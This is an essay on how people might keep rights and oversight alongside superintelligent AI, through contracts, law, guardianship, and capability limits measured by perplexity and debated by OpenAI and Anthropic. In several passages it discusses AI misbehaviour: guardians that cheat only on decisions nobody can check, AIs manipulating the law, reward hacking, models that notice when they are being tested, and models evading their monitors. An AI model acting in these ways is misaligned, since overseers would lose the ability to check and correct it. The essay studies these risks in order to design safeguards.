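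This works only while the AI's time is scarce. If it could run another copy of itself for a dollar an hour, the copy would do the books for a dollar, and the person's time would be worth at most 20 cents an hour. The person would also use land and energy that could run more copies. Comparative advantage means the two sides will usually have something to trade, but the trade may be worth much less than what the AI could take.

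Salib and Goldstein mostly set aside the strongest systems, which could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from it. Their proposal covers moderately powerful AIs, which would run a real risk by starting a fight. They mention the small cleaner fish that swim safely into predators' mouths to eat the debris on their teeth. This arrangement can work without the fish understanding the predator, as long as the predator still needs its teeth cleaned.

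In the last row, fear of other AIs keeps the peace, as in Hanson's plan. An AI might also keep the peace because it cared about people. If it valued people keeping what they have at more than 3,000, it would prefer peace in every row. But people would then be safe because of the AI's values, which Hanson hoped they could stop worrying about.

Contract rights are also narrower than the rights people owe to one another. Schwitzgebel's *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) considers AIs that might or might not be persons in the moral sense. Granting them full rights risks sacrificing real human interests for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice, while refusing risks doing terrible wrongs to beings that matter as much as people do. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a Center for AI Safety paper that suggests escaping the dilemma by removing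 whatever might give an AI a claim to rights. He thinks this would damage alignment and turn AIs and people into adversaries. Salib and Goldstein's approach avoids the question, since a contract can be useful to both sides whether or not the AI is a person.

### When AIs write and enforce the law

Hanson's retirees and Salib and Goldstein's traders both depend on the law staying roughly as people made it. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) doubts that it would. He imagines a founder using AI agents to run a start-up. One agent collects data from websites and may break their terms of use, so in practice it is subject to the law even if no court regards it as a person. It could also buy data under a contract and sue if the data never arrived, which would make it a consumer of law. AI systems can already draft statutes, interpret contracts and write opinions like those of judges. As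 they take over more of this work, they also become producers and enforcers of law.

It is reassuring for people when AIs use the law, because an AI that relies on courts to collect its debts has an interest in courts that work. It is more dangerous for AIs to write and enforce the law. Hanson admits that the natives of a democracy might worry about immigrants who could vote to overturn the laws that help the natives prosper. But AIs that drafted and interpreted the law could change it without a vote. Kolt expects that legal doctrine might become more centralised and brittle, and easier for AIs to manipulate. He hopes that humans and AIs will reshape the law together in a way that preserves human agency.

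The weaker party would then have to understand much more. Suppose your right to your house depended on a million-page legal code that only AIs could understand. You could ask an AI lawyer whether the house was still yours, but you could not check the answer. People might insist on keeping a few short rules in plain language, which nobody could change without a human vote. That would help only if somebody enforced the rules as humans read them. The chiefs at Waitangi had nobody to enforce their reading of the treaty.

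### Guardians for people who cannot follow the proceedings

Many people already have legal rights that someone else has to use for them. For example, a baby can inherit a house, and a man with advanced dementia can sue the driver who injured him.

In *Zoopolis* (2011), the writer Sue Donaldson and the philosopher Will Kymlicka extend this idea to domesticated animals, which they argue should count as citizens of the societies they live in. The obvious objection is that a cow cannot help decide how its society runs, as citizens do. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer with dependent agency, which means taking part in decisions through others who interpret and represent one's wishes. They take the idea from work on people with severe intellectual disabilities, whose families and carers learn to recognise what they want from their expressions, sounds and habits. A dog can likewise show which places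 and people it likes, and someone who knows it well can speak for it when a town decides where dogs may go.

For this to work, an animal needs preferences, a way to show them, and a person who pays attention, but it doesn't need to understand town planning. People would start from a much better position with a superintelligence, because they can say what they want and complain when they don't get it.

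In England and Wales, a "litigation friend" conducts a lawsuit for an adult who lacks the capacity to do so. The litigation friend must be able to act fairly and competently and must have no interest that conflicts with the adult's, and a judge must approve any settlement. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, anyone who decides for another person must consider that person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and whether a less restrictive choice would achieve the same purpose. Capacity under the Act depends on the particular decision, so someone who cannot manage investments may still choose where to live. On the same principle, people would not need a guardian for everything just because a superintelligence understood some things that they could not.

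A guardian has to understand both what the client wants and what the other side proposes. No human guardian could do this if the proposal were beyond human understanding. An AI guardian might, but people would need a way to tell whether it was loyal. In an ordinary case, the judge supervising a guardian can understand the settlement at least as well as the guardian does, but supervision can still fail. In 2019 a Nevada court sent April Parks, a private guardian, to prison for exploiting elderly people the courts had placed in her care. A judge reviewing an AI guardian would know less than the guardian about every difficult point. Two AIs could argue the matter in front of the judge, but this would help only if the debate ended in a question the judge could answer.

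Checking some results would catch a careless cheat. Suppose people can check one in ten of a guardian's decisions, picked at random, and a corrupt guardian cheats in one decision out of five. Each decision then has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it, and the chance of exposing it at least once in 100 decisions is about 87 per cent. But a guardian that could tell which decisions people were able to check would cheat only on the others, and these checks would never expose it.

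Some safeguards require less understanding. People could choose guardians from several developers and forbid them to profit from their decisions. They could keep the right to dismiss a guardian without giving a reason, which Conitzer's ants never had over their council. They could also forbid a guardian to agree to irreversible changes unless people understand and approve them. This last rule looks the most useful, because people often discover that they dislike an arrangement only after living with it. However, they would miss some good opportunities that are irreversible. The rule would also fail if the guardian or the superintelligence changed what people liked, because people would then not want to undo anything.

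Guardianship could therefore make up for some of the difference in understanding, but not for the difference in power. A litigation friend is useful because the court can make the losing side pay. A superintelligence could refuse people's requests even if a guardian put their case perfectly.

### Keeping the gap small

People could avoid these difficulties by not building a mind so far above their own. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence. It argued that even if an AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

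This argument is stronger than it may seem. People might see no need to control an AI they were sure was aligned, but they would find it hard to be sure if they could not understand what it was doing. They would also face strong pressure to leave decisions to a system that usually made better ones. Mowshowitz, who opposes handing the future to AI, concedes that once a superintelligence exists, all the known alternatives look worse in some way.

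A limit would also be easier to enforce. Like a law against cruelty to dogs, it would apply to people, and the people who run companies are no stronger or cleverer than the people who run courts. But this advantage lasts only until somebody builds the system the limit is supposed to prevent.

### Measuring intelligence by perplexity

A limit needs something to measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recommends perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text that it did not see in training and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its average loss is

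L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. It would be as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing the toss of a coin.

Pachocki reports the loss, which he calls log-perplexity, for successive OpenAI models on the company's own code. The perplexities below assume that he uses natural logarithms, as in the formula.

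| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 (expected) | About 2.0 | Unknown |

Perplexity fell by only about a fifth between GPT-3.5 and the model that began to solve famous problems. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki says he does not know which will appear as perplexity falls further. He calls a system with such unpredictable abilities "an alien mind". He also thinks AI could set off a rapid series of discoveries about how to train models as early as 2027, and that research on monitoring would probably not keep up.

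He therefore proposes that developers agree not to pass a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning are becoming less dependable, so one possible milestone is a replacement for them.

Pachocki acknowledges several problems with his measure. Companies test their models on different data, and a perplexity score does not correspond to any task that people care about. The score also doesn't reflect improvements made after a model has learned to predict text. Loss cannot fall below some unknown level, because no text is completely predictable. Near that level, a tiny improvement in the score might mean a large increase in intelligence.

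Perplexity also poses a problem for a limit that is supposed to be relative to people, because it describes only the machine. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models of the time. On this scale, machines passed people years ago, when people could still follow nearly everything the machines did. A perplexity score can help rank one company's models, but it does not show how much of a model's thinking people can understand.

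### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the main evidence, a comparison of the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

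| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model much better at reasoning without improving its loss. A low loss therefore suggests that a model is at least fairly capable, but a high loss does not rule out a very capable model.

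A limit on loss might make AI less safe. Companies could respond by building smaller models and relying more on reinforcement learning, which sometimes teaches a model to raise its score instead of doing the task. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that Anthropic's recent larger models have scored better on an automated test for misaligned behaviour. Fable 5.2 scored 2.67 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, where lower is better. Kaplan warns that these results are hard to interpret, because models have also become better at noticing when someone is testing them.

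Kaplan would combine several measures, including a capability score taken after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the figures. Companies would also wait some time before using a new model to help build its successor. The evasion tests seem the most relevant here because, unlike loss, they compare a model with the people and tools supervising it.

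Other responses mostly agree that the measure is useful but incomplete. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz writes that Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data and reported 0.819. The two companies' scores were comparable only because Microsoft had access to the data and splits text into tokens in the same way. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models improved enormously. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 6 December 2026) argues for paying at least as much attention to how much of the work of building models AI does, and to whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

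### Who would enforce a limit?

Neither company has said where the first limit should be. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no threshold or date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal also does not specify what the safety milestone is, how it would be measured or who would verify it. Without these details, a company could exceed any limit and say its safeguards were sufficient.

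Outside inspection is possible, but the companies currently control it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an inspection in which METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers have to trust METR about evidence they cannot see, much as a client trusts a guardian. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its own risk assessors have.

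Voluntary restraint is just as hard to check. Anthropic says it moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and that it will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* replies that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. But the article accepts that some delay happened, because Anthropic also reported one in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

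A company also has to believe that its rivals will comply. OpenAI reports that it paused work on its most capable models in September to improve safety and security, without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. Many people expect Chinese companies to overtake American ones that slow down, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* presents this as less of a risk. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. Slower American progress would leave them with less to copy. If this is right, a country could enforce a limit on its own companies for some time without a treaty.

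Regulators might find it easier to limit what goes into AI research than to limit how intelligent the resulting AI is. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest restricting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Companies would try to relabel this work as something else, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count too many activities than too few. But the limit would need regular revision. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed, because its methods had become more efficient.

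### What people can learn before a full trial

Nobody can test an institution for superintelligence before superintelligence exists, and by then it may be too late to correct a mistake. Working through a design can still expose a missing part, such as a limit with nobody to verify it, and show which unknown facts matter most. In Salib and Goldstein's game, changing one payoff from 5,000 to 3,999 meant that protection from mistreatment could no longer keep the peace. Nobody knows the real payoffs, so it would be unwise to stake much on that protection alone. In the extended game, the result depends on how much an AI would gain from people each year, which cannot be worked out by reasoning about contracts.

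Researchers could test some parts of these institutions now. They could give volunteers an AI guardian for negotiations in a subject the volunteers know nothing about, and secretly instruct some of the guardians to cheat. Experts in the subject could then count how often each safeguard exposed a cheat or limited the damage. The test could rule out safeguards that failed even under these conditions, but it would not show how the others would perform against a guardian that the experts could not understand either.

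Limits on AI are the easiest to try, because they apply to companies that already exist. Two companies could agree on a numerical limit, let the same auditors measure both, and publish the results. We would learn the most when one of them reached the limit with a better model ready to train and a competitor close behind.
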